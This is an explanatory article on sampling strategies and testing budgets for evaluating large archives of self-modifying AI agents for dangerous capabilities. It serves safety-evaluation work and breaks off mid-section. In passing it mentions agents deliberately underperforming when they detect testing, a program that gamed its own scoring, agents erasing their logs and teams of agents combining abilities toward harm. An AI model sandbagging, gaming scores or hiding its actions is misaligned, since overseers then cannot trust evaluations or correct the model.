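# Evaluation budgets and sampling strategies for testing large populations of AI agents for dangerous capabilities

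## Why large populations of agents cannot all be tested fully

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web. Developers and government institutes test the more powerful agents for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. These tests usually cover one system or a handful, but some methods of building agents produce hundreds or thousands of variants and keep adding more. A thorough test of one agent can cost thousands of dollars, so whoever is responsible for a large collection can test only some of the agents and has to infer what the others can do.

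Statisticians face the same kind of problem in factory inspection and screening for rare diseases. Populations of agents add further difficulties because they change during testing and their members are derived from one another. Few experiments have directly tested for dangerous capabilities at this scale, so most of the available guidance comes from smaller populations, related problems or calculation.

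### How a search comes to hold so many agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that starts from one coding agent and rewrites it again and again. Each agent consists of Python code around a language model that itself never changes. This code, the scaffold, sets the prompts, the tools and the order of work. The system stores its agents in an archive, meaning the collection that a search keeps and can build on. (The population is the wider term, for all the agents that a search holds at one time.)

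Each iteration of the loop starts by choosing a parent from the archive, where an agent's chance of being chosen is proportional to its weight w = s × h. The factor s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) rises with α, the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves, and h = 1/(1 + n) falls with n, the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of the tasks (0.047). Weak agents therefore still have a real chance of producing descendants.

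Next, a separate model reads the logs of the parent's work on a coding task and proposes one improvement, such as a tool that edits part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. The parent writes this change into its own code to produce the child. The system then scores the child on a coding benchmark, giving more tasks to children that do well on the first few. The main experiment used SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Finally, the system keeps the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low, and otherwise discards it.

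One run of 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Of the new agents, 51.3% could still edit code, which would put about 40 agents in the final archive. The best one solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent.

The lenient admission rule keeps low-scoring agents because they may lead to better ones. The system's best score was 23.0% when Zhang and colleagues made it build only on its latest working agent, and 39.7% when they made it build only on the top scorer. The best agent's ancestors also included two agents that scored worse than their own parents. An operator who discarded low scorers to reduce testing would probably lose some of the archive's benefit.

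Other searches use different rules for keeping agents. *Organon* (2026), a system for scientific discovery, at first keeps only the highest scorers, up to a fixed capacity. *SelfSearch* (2026) follows two lineages (a lineage is an agent and its chain of ancestors) for ten generations, and stores every version but evaluates only the final two agents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the archive loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that agents can also rewrite the procedure that produces the modifications. Later agents in such a search may come from a different process than earlier ones, so test results from the first generations are a weaker guide to the last.

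These agent searches are still small, and finding a larger one means looking at programs that are not agents. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used an engine called OpenEvolve to find better rules for discarding parts of a language model's working memory. Their longest completed run went through 1,500 iterations in about three weeks, with a population of 600 split among 12 "islands", which evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best members. The members are short programs, and only about 12% of the candidates passed the first stage of scoring. The run is evidence that the search software works at this scale, but not that anyone has maintained 600 capable agents.

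### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation gives an agent tasks whose completion would show that it could contribute to serious harm. The tester compares the result with a threshold set in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, names the main areas: cyber attacks, weapons-related knowledge, manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy.

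A hazardous agent is one that would exceed the threshold if someone tested it with enough effort. The definition mentions effort because failing a test is weaker evidence than passing it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. An agent that completes the task has the competence, but one that fails may lack it or may only have needed another attempt or more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the worst possible, and it judges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. That judgement is about frontier AI systems, on which testers can spend far more than on one member of an archive.

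Capability is also different from propensity. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. An agent can have either without the other. For example, one agent may be able to write a working exploit but never do so unasked, while another may try to erase its own logs and fail.

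A model's capability and its propensity for unsafe behaviour are poor guides to each other. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared the unsafe propensities of language models with their standing on LMArena, a public ranking of general ability, and found the two largely unrelated. Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top for both ability and unsafe propensity, while Claude 4 Sonnet combined high ability with a much lower unsafe propensity. The comparison covers separate models rather than a population of agents, and general ability is not the same as dangerous capability, but the result is still a reason to keep the two kinds of evidence separate. Many experiments on evolving agents count unsafe behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests, and a rise in that count does not show that any agent has become more able to do harm. Methods for measuring propensity are also less mature than those for measuring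 capability. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), most propensity indicators simply aggregate a tendency, without a formal model like those that relate ability to task difficulty.

A single test of the underlying language model is not a reliable guide to every agent that uses it, because the scaffold can also change what an agent can do. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, the first agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%, although both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and differed only in their scaffolds. These tasks tested coding rather than dangerous capabilities, but there is no obvious reason why a scaffold that helps an agent repair software would not also help it attack software.

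Testing only the best agent has a similar weakness. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tasks at least one member of a population could solve. In one run of an existing search method, the population solved 9 more of the 60 coding tasks than its best agent did. Some of that gap may be luck, because twenty agents that each try a task once have more chances than one agent does. Even so, the best agent could not do everything that the population could, and an agent with a middling score could just as well have a dangerous ability.

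### What testing costs

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents with 9 models on 9 benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts, each a single attempt by one agent at one task, cost about $40,000 in total. The average was $1.84 per rollout, but costs vary widely. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found that a single task on a 50-task version of SWE-bench cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the scaffold. The most expensive run on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web search and reasoning, cost $2,829.

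None of these benchmarks tests for dangerous capabilities. *SecProbe* (2026) comes closer, since it evaluates coding agents on software vulnerabilities. It estimates that running 353 tasks once on nine models under two scaffolds costs about $5,000, or roughly $280 for each combination of model and scaffold. That covers only one area of risk, and repeated runs cost more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

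The nearest precedent for testing a large population of agents is testing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. EleutherAI, a research group, released 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 Pythia language models, 2,464 in all, so that others could study how models change during training. Hugging Face cites Perlitz and colleagues' observation that evaluating checkpoints in this way may cost more than the pretraining did. These were static tests, in which a model answers fixed questions, and they are cheap compared with agent tests.

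Static tests have also become far cheaper since then. On HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, Perlitz and colleagues could cut the computation 100 to 200 times and still put the models in nearly the same order. Agent tests have so far allowed a saving of only 2 to 3.5 times, by Hugging Face's account. (The reductions that Ndzomga reports, between 44% and 70% of the tasks, work out at 1.8 to 3.3 times.)

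Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten than static ones for several reasons. A static benchmark may contain thousands of questions, many of them redundant, so a hundred well-chosen ones can represent the rest. Agent benchmarks often start with only dozens or hundreds of tasks. Each task also requires a complete run of many steps, which selecting a subset of tasks does not shorten, and the outcome varies from run to run. Finally, an agent's score depends on its scaffold, so a subset of tasks that worked well for earlier agents may give a misleading score for a new one.

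Even this modest saving may not be available for dangerous-capability tests. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. The shorter test ranks agents very well but predicts their absolute scores much less reliably. With the best method of choosing tasks, the share of variation in full scores that it could predict fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the new agent had an unfamiliar scaffold, as every agent does in an archive like that of the Darwin Gödel Machine. A dangerous-capability test must establish whether an agent has crossed a fixed threshold, not whether it ranks above other agents. The method also removes the tasks that almost no agent has solved, which are likely to be the ones that matter for such a test. Ndzomga advises against using the method when the tester needs to make absolute claims about capability.

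### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a search adds 200 new agents to its archive in each of 25 weekly generations and discards none, ending with 5,000. A full test, meaning the dangerous-capability evaluation of one agent, costs $2,000. This price is an assumption, but not an extravagant one, since it would pay for about seven passes through a set of tasks like SecProbe's. The total testing budget is $500,000.

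Testing all 5,000 agents once would cost $10 million, twenty times the budget. The budget covers 250 full tests, enough for one agent in twenty. If the tester examined every new agent from the first week on, the money would run out early in the second week. Even if the cost could be cut by a factor of 3.5 without loss, testing all the agents would still cost about $2.9 million, almost six times the budget.

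A larger budget for the whole project would not necessarily close the gap either. The Darwin Gödel Machine spent about $275 per child agent, all costs included. At that rate, the 5,000 agents would cost about $1.4 million to make and seven times as much to test. The imbalance grows with cheaper models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that scoring an agent on 60 tasks from Polyglot, a smaller coding benchmark, costs about $5. At around that price, a search can add agents much faster than anyone can test them at $2,000 each.

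The tester therefore has to decide which agents to examine and how much to spend on each. The tester could choose the highest scorers, the agents that behave least like the others, the newest arrivals or a random sample. The same $500,000 pays for 1,000 tests at $500, 250 at $2,000 or 125 at $4,000. Cheaper tests cover more of the archive but are more likely to pass a hazardous agent as safe.

The remaining choice is when to run the tests. Ten tests a week would use up the budget exactly as the search ends. Using it up earlier could catch a hazardous agent before it has descendants, but would leave no tests for agents that appear later, and unwelcome variants can appear very late. In Poudel and colleagues' 1,500-iteration run, a program that gamed its own scoring appeared at iteration 1,264. This was a flaw in behaviour, not a dangerous capability. Retests also count against the same 250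 tests.

### Agents, lineages and teams

Testing a single agent at a single moment can miss some hazards. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on agents that store memories, skills and working rules and reuse them later. They argue that a piece of information can be harmless when an agent first stores it and become unsafe once a later version treats it as an instruction or as permission to use a tool. A test of either version alone can miss the step at which this happened. Testers would have to compare an agent with its ancestors and, after a repair, check its descendants too. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether repairs reach descendants.

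A team of agents may be dangerous even if each member would pass testing on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that several moderate abilities may support effective action when a suitable workflow combines them, so an assessment should cover how they interact as well as each one separately. The paper argues this point but does not measure it. The coding result of Yan and colleagues gives some idea of what a team might gain, since a group that sent every task to the right member could solve up to nine tasks that the best agent in that run could not.

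A tester cannot test every combination of agents. The 5,000 agents in the running example form 5,000 × 4,999 / 2 pairs, or about 12.5 million, and fully testing each pair at $2,000 would cost about $25 billion. There are more than 20 billion groups of three. The 250 individual tests include no pairs, and spending the whole budget on pairs instead would cover only one in 50,000. Knowing how the agents will run can reduce the number of combinations to test. If the operator lets agents exchange messages, files or tools only within a few intended teams, most pairs never interact, and the tester can concentrate on those teams.

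## The chance that a random sample misses a rare hazardous agent

The simplest way to use a limited testing budget is to draw agents at random and give each one a full test. This requires no theory about which agents are dangerous, and counting alone is enough to calculate its chance of success. The calculation assumes that the full test flags every hazardous agent and no others. Real tests miss some hazardous agents, which lowers the chance of detection.

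### Finding at least one of K hazardous agents

An archive holds N agents, K of them hazardous, and the tester draws n agents without replacement, so that nobody tests the same agent twice. Write C(N, n) for the number of ways to choose n agents from N. Random drawing makes all of these samples equally likely. A sample that misses every hazardous agent must come entirely from the other N − K agents, and there are C(N − K, n) such samples. The chance of finding at least one hazardous agent is therefore

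P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n).

An easier version comes from following the hazardous agents one at a time. The first stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, the second stays out with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), which is almost the same number when N is large. Treating all K factors as equal gives

P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^K.

In the running example, 250 tests cover 5% of the 5,000 agents, so each hazardous agent has a 95% chance of not being sampled, and the approximation becomes 1 − 0.95^K. The table gives exact values.

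| Hazardous agents in the archive | Chance that 250 tests find at least one | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Cost of those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4,750 | $9.5 million |
| 5 | 23% | 2,253 | $4.5 million |
| 10 | 40% | 1,294 | $2.6 million |
| 50 | 92% | 290 | $580,000 |
| 100 | 99% | 147 | $294,000 |

The budget is nearly adequate for a hazard shared by one agent in a hundred, but far too small if only one agent is hazardous. That agent is equally likely to be anywhere in the archive, so a 95% chance of catching it requires testing 95% of the agents.

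Inspectors of nuclear material have used this calculation for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks samples of the items that a facility has declared and, according to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, measures performance by the probability of finding at least one defective item. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann's *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* gives the corresponding sample size as n = N(1 − β^(1/K)), where β is the chance of a miss that the inspectors will accept. This is the approximation above, solved for n. It slightly overestimates the sample size needed, but Krieger and Burr found that the exact calculation saves at most three samples in any case relevant to safeguards. With 50 hazardous agents among 5,000, the approximation gives 291 tests instead of 290.

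The safeguards problem is easier than the agent problem in one respect. Lu and colleagues set K to the number of items that must be defective before the missing material adds up to a quantity worth detecting. If a thief has to take material from 50 items, a modest sample will probably include one of them. There is no such minimum for agents, because one agent that can carry out a serious attack may be dangerous enough on its own, and anyone who holds its code can copy it. The most important case may therefore be K = 1, where random sampling performs worst.

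### What a clean sample supports

Suppose the tester runs all 250 tests and finds no hazardous agents. The usual way to interpret this result is to rule out the values of K that would have made it unlikely. If the archive contained 59 hazardous agents, a random sample would miss all of them 4.8% of the time. With 58, it would miss them just over 5% of the time. The tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the archive contains at most 58 hazardous agents, or about 1.2% of the total.

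A shortcut known as the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. If a share p of a very large population is hazardous, each draw misses with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p is the value that makes this equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

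With 250 clean tests, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%, which would be 60 agents. The exact figure is slightly lower because the archive is finite and the tester has already cleared 250 of its agents.

The size of the archive hardly affects the limit on prevalence. If the archive held 50,000 agents, 250 clean tests would still support a limit of about 1.2%. But that would be nearly 600 agents, and if only one agent were hazardous, the chance of sampling it would fall from 5% to 0.5%. As an archive grows, a fixed sample size therefore gives about the same percentage limit, but more hazardous agents could remain undetected.

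The 95% is the probability of detecting the hazard if it is present at the assumed prevalence, but it is easily misread as the probability that the hazard is absent. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology*, a study of African swine fever in Timor-Leste, calculates that a planned survey of an island with a population of 5,000, the same size as the archive in the running example, needed 29 random samples to detect the disease at a prevalence of 10%. The paper describes a clean result as a 5% probability that the population is diseased at that prevalence, but 5% is the probability of a clean sample if the prevalence is 10%. The probability that the disease is present also depends on how likely it was before sampling.

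### Low prevalence and absence

A clean sample can be good evidence that hazardous agents are rare while being almost no evidence that there are none. Suppose that, before testing, a tester considers it equally likely that the archive contains no hazardous agents and that it contains exactly one. After 250 clean tests, the probability that it contains one falls from 50% to 48.7%. If the two possibilities were instead no hazardous agents and 50, the same result would lower the probability of 50 hazardous agents from 50% to about 7%. In the single-agent case, halving the odds that the archive contains a hazardous agent would take 2,500 clean tests.

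Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds the same contrast in tests of a single model, where the trials are prompts instead of agents. If certification requires 299 clean trials, meaning trials with no harmful response, a model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of being wrongly certified. Clean trials provide much less evidence about rare harms. After 520 clean prompts, the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall only to 0.77 times their earlier value. For any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds that the harm rate is that high rather than half as high. Kaur compared eight existing test suites with these limits and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

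An archive of agents is finite, unlike the supply of Kaur's prompts, so a tester with enough money could examine all 5,000 agents. The tester could establish that none is hazardous only by examining every agent with a perfect test. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, which concerns disease surveillance, makes the same point about infected individuals and adds that perfect tests do not exist.

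One confirmed hazardous agent proves that hazardous agents exist, however rare they are, whereas a sample with none only limits how common they are likely to be. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies this asymmetry to auditing AI research agents. The audit tests whether an agent's result depended on its experiments. Fresh agents receive the same starting information, but no new measurements, and try to match the result. If one succeeds, there is another route to the result, which disproves the claim that it depended on the experiments. If none succeeds, the audit supports only an upper limit on how often a fresh agent would. For example, if fresh agents succeed 1% of the time, there is a 38% chance that 96 attempts will all fail.

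The operator's plans determine which of the two claims is needed. If the limit holds, an agent picked at random from the archive and deployed has at most about a 1.2% chance of being hazardous, which may be acceptable. But low prevalence offers little reassurance in other situations. Operators seldom pick at random and instead deploy the agents that perform best. The search also favours some agents as parents, so a hazardous agent that is one in 5,000 today may have many descendants later. If someone steals or publishes the archive, other people get every agent in it.

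### Sample sizes in recent audits

Several audit proposals from 2026 choose their sample sizes with this arithmetic. To rule out a failure rate of ε or more with confidence 1 − α, an auditor needs n clean results such that (1 − ε)^n ≤ α, or

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − ε).

| Rate to rule out | Clean results needed at 95% confidence | Clean results needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
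| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

Ning and colleagues chose a limit of 5% at 99% confidence, which requires 90 attempts without a success. In the audits that passed, none of the 96 attempts succeeded, which gave a limit of 4.7%. Each attempt was a fresh run of an AI agent, so this is one of the closer precedents for sampling agents. But the runs all used one fixed configuration rather than an archive of different programs, and they tested for a scientific result instead of a dangerous capability. They were also cheap, with one audit costing about $61 for 504 model sessions, including controls and other comparisons. In the running example, 90 full tests would cost $180,000 and, if none found a hazard, would rule out only the possibility that 250 or more of the 5,000 agents are hazardous.

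The number 90 also appears in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which proposes that independent auditors check whether researchers understand the AI-written work they are responsible for. If 5% of contributions would fail, 90 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one. If 25% would fail, 17 audits are enough, which the paper considers a modest quarterly budget. These calculations assume random selection and independent failures. When failures are less common, the paper recommends using signs of risk to choose what to audit. Seventeen random audits would reveal a widespread loss of understanding but would probably miss a single badly understood contribution.

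The tolerance matters as much as the confidence level. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, found no false admissions among 20 components and calculated an upper limit of 13.9% on the false admission rate. That result passed because the protocol had set a 20% tolerance in advance. In the running example, a 20% tolerance would mean accepting up to 1,000 hazardous agents.

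Auditors who want to make several claims at once need still more tests. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) deals with systems that narrow a large collection to a shortlist and may drop items that belong on it. Ruling out a miss rate of 10% for one such system at 95% confidence takes 29 clean checks. Ruling it out for ten systems, with 95% confidence that all ten claims are right, takes 51 clean checks on each, because the auditor must divide the 5% allowance for error by ten. Likewise, if an archive is split into ten groups of 500 agents and each group has 25 clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that no group contains more than 93 hazardous agents, or about 19% of its members.

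### Relatives in the sample

Agents in an archive descend from one another, and an agent may inherit a dangerous ability from its parent. Statistical formulas often fail when the members of a sample resemble each other, but the detection formula still holds if the tester draws individual agents at random. It depends on the number of hazardous agents, not on their positions in the family tree. If there are ten hazardous agents, 250 tests have a 40% chance of finding at least one, whether the ten share a lineage or are unrelated.

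The formula fails if the tester chooses lineages and then takes several agents from each. Testers may do this because related agents can share a test environment or make results easier to compare. Suppose the archive consists of 250 separate lineages of 20 agents each, and all 20 agents in one lineage have a dangerous ability. (Real lineages branch and share ancestors, so this is a simplification.) A random sample of 250 agents has a 64% chance of including at least one of the dangerous agents. If the tester instead uses the 250 tests on whole lineages, they cover only 12 or 13 lineages, and the chance of including the dangerous one is about 5%.

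Spreading the tests across lineages has the opposite effect. Testing one randomly chosen agent from each lineage also takes 250 tests and would be certain to catch the dangerous lineage. If the 20 hazardous agents were scattered over 20 different lineages, the chance of catching at least one would be 64%, the same as with ordinary random sampling. When the tester knows the family tree, spreading the tests over it does not lower the chance of detection in this example and may raise it a great deal.

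Surveys of farm animals face the same difficulty, since animals from one herd tend to be alike. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes the standard correction, called the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ.

Here b is the number of animals the survey takes from each herd, and the correlation ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between herds. If ρ is 0, members of a herd are no more alike than animals from different herds. If ρ is 1, all members of a herd are identical in the trait under study. Dividing the sample size by D gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would estimate prevalence equally well.

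With 20 agents from each lineage and a correlation of 0.5, D = 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 250 tests then tell the tester about as much about prevalence as 24 independent ones. Used as a rough guide to a clean result, 24 tests would support a limit of about 12% instead of 1.2%. (The guide is rough because the design effect describes the precision of an estimate, not the chance of finding nothing.)

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. Stevenson gives typical values of 0 to 0.05 for non-communicable animal diseases and calls values above 0.4 uncommon. At 0.05, the effective sample size would be 128. Agents that differ by one edit share nearly all their code, which suggests they resemble each other more than cows in a herd do, but a single edit could also make an agent dangerous. A tester could estimate the correlation for an archive by testing several members of a few lineages, but if the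 hazard is rare, most of those lineages would contain no dangerous agents and reveal little about it.

Repeated tests of the same thing raise the same issue. Counting each of the 20 components in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* separately under each test regime gives 54 clean results and lowers the upper limit from 13.9% to 5.4%. The paper bases its verdict on the 20 components and gives the larger count only as a description. Likewise, ten clean runs of one agent count as only one clean agent.

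### Whether graded scores reveal more than pass or fail

All these calculations ignore how close each agent comes to the threshold. An agent that completes nine of the ten steps of an attack counts as clean, as does one that completes none, although the first is a reason to suspect that the population may contain a more dangerous agent. If testers record how far each agent gets, they may be able to estimate how far the best untested agents would get.

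*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) develops such a method for queries to a language model. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before release and then receive millions from users. Even if no test query produces a harmful answer, some are more likely to produce one than others. The method gives each query an elicitation probability p, the chance that a random answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. It then uses these values to estimate the highest p in a much larger set of queries.

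The estimate relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of distribution, the upper tail approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, and proceed as follows. They convert each probability into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For the ten highest scores, they plot the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ, and fit a straight line:

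ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

To forecast the worst of n queries, they extend the line to the point where S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert this score back into a probability. On this line, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more gives a p of about 0.006 for one query in 10,000 and 0.02 for one in 100,000.

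The main experiment tested two Claude models and their base versions on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most cases, this was the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. That probability is quick to compute but is only a proxy for useful help.

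The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, missed by 2.4, a factor of about 250. Of the forecasts, 72% fell within one order of magnitude, but some of the rest missed by far more. Forecasts for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 came within one order of magnitude 86% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance about safety, and this happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

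The method did better on other versions of the task. When the researchers forecast how often queries would exceed a set probability that almost none in the sample had exceeded, the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell curve. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

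Jones and colleagues note that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to chance, and that the sample may be too small to show the shape of the extreme tail. They also note that they drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so the experiments do not show what happens when users behave differently from testers.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines where the errors come from. The forecast relies on the tail staying straight beyond the observed scores and on the sample including the kinds of input that produce the highest scores. Using real user prompts with a toxicity label, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one of the worse cases, a line fitted to 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low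 for a set of 2,050, only about eight times as many. They also showed that random error alone tends to make the forecast too high, which fits the pattern Jones and colleagues found. This bias gives some protection, but it does not help when the sample lacks a rare and dangerous kind of input.

To apply the method to an archive, we replace queries with agents. Extrapolating from 250 agents to 5,000 is a factor of 20, near the low end of the factors of 10 to 900 that Jones and colleagues used. Suppose a test scores agents from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 80. Of the 250 agents in the sample, one in 25 scores above 40 and the best scores 55. If frequency keeps falling at the same rate, agents become ten times rarer with each further 15 points. The best of 5,000 would then score about 75, and the expected number above 80 would be 0.43. This estimate is far more informative than a limit of 58,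 but it depends heavily on the rate. The expected number would be 1.1 if agents became ten times rarer every 20 points, and 0.17 if they did so every 12 points.

The extrapolation also depends on assumptions that an archive may violate. The score must measure progress towards the dangerous capability on the same scale for every agent. If nearly all agents score zero, there are too few high scores to extrapolate from. The untested agents must also come from the same distribution as the sample, with no rare type that behaves differently. This is doubtful in a search that rewards breakthroughs, because one new tool could raise a small lineage's scores far above the rest, and a sample of 250 could easily miss that lineage. The ten highest scores may also belong to close relatives, in which case the line fitted to them describes one lineage rather than the whole archive.

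Finally, each score must be accurate, and scoring agents accurately is expensive. Jones and colleagues could compute most of their probabilities with a single pass through the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) replaced such proxies with direct estimates of how often a query produces a harmful answer. It sampled answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrected for the difference between the two versions. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, but estimating a probability near 1 in 10,000 still took about 500 samples. Kapoor and colleagues measured an average cost of $1.84 per attempt on agent benchmarks. At that rate, 500 attempts at one task would cost $920, almost half the price of a full test.

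Angell and colleagues also studied queries to a model. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to an agent in a simple grid world, but they sampled layouts of the world, not agents. An archive forecast would therefore be an untested extension of the method. The limit of 58 is much weaker, but if the test is perfect, it requires only that the tester drew the agents at random. An operator could learn from a forecast that 250 clean tests are not enough, but not which agent is hazardous.

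## How much effort to spend on each agent tested

A test's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a hazardous agent. The sampling calculations so far use s = 1, but real tests are less sensitive because the tester may stop the agent too early, the agent may succeed in only some of its runs, or the grader may overlook a success. An agent may also perform badly on purpose if it can tell that it is being tested, and extra runs do not reliably overcome that.

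The measurements of how effort affects sensitivity come from tests of separate language models, not from archives of evolved agents, so applying them to the running example is an extrapolation.

### Token limits

Testers usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use in a run, to keep costs predictable. The cap limits test-time compute, the computation an agent uses while it works on a task, and can decide whether the agent passes or fails. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised its caps far above the usual level in 2026. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite only when the cap reached 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million.

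AISI also uses a longer exercise called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, a tester would have recorded a failure for every model, even after repeating the test.

A token cap lowers an agent's success rate most on long tasks. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A serious attack is more likely to resemble the long tasks. In some of its work, AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens because the newest models would otherwise solve too much of the suite to be compared. A cap like this is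 useful for ranking models but not for testing an agent against a threshold.

Extra tokens help much more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared the usual published budgets with much larger ones. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by 11.7 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, going from 16 million to 30 million raised them by only 0.3 points. The cyber tasks were among those most affected by the token limit, since all ten models tested on them were still improving at 50 million tokens.

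An agent that reaches the cap might still have failed with a higher one. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a 2026 testing exercise, one model used up its tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but a much larger budget made almost no difference. Testers can learn more by checking whether the success rate is still rising at the cap, which doesn't require a separate set of runs at each level. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) takes completed runs and imposes lower budgets afterwards, counting only what the agent had achieved by that point. A few very long runs on a varied sample of agents would therefore show how much each lower cap would have missed.

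A single long run is affordable, but a test needs many tasks and several runs of each. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, reports that runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and under $60 at most. At $10 per run, five runs on each of AISI's 71 narrow cyber tasks would cost about $3,550, well above the $2,000 in the running example.

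### Runs that come out differently

Even with enough tokens, the same agent may succeed in one run and fail in the next. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) measured this variation with a tool called AgentRelBench. Nine models completed 2,128 runs across 20 office tasks in a simulated company. Each run started with a fresh copy of the company's database. After each run, software compared the database with its starting state and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task.

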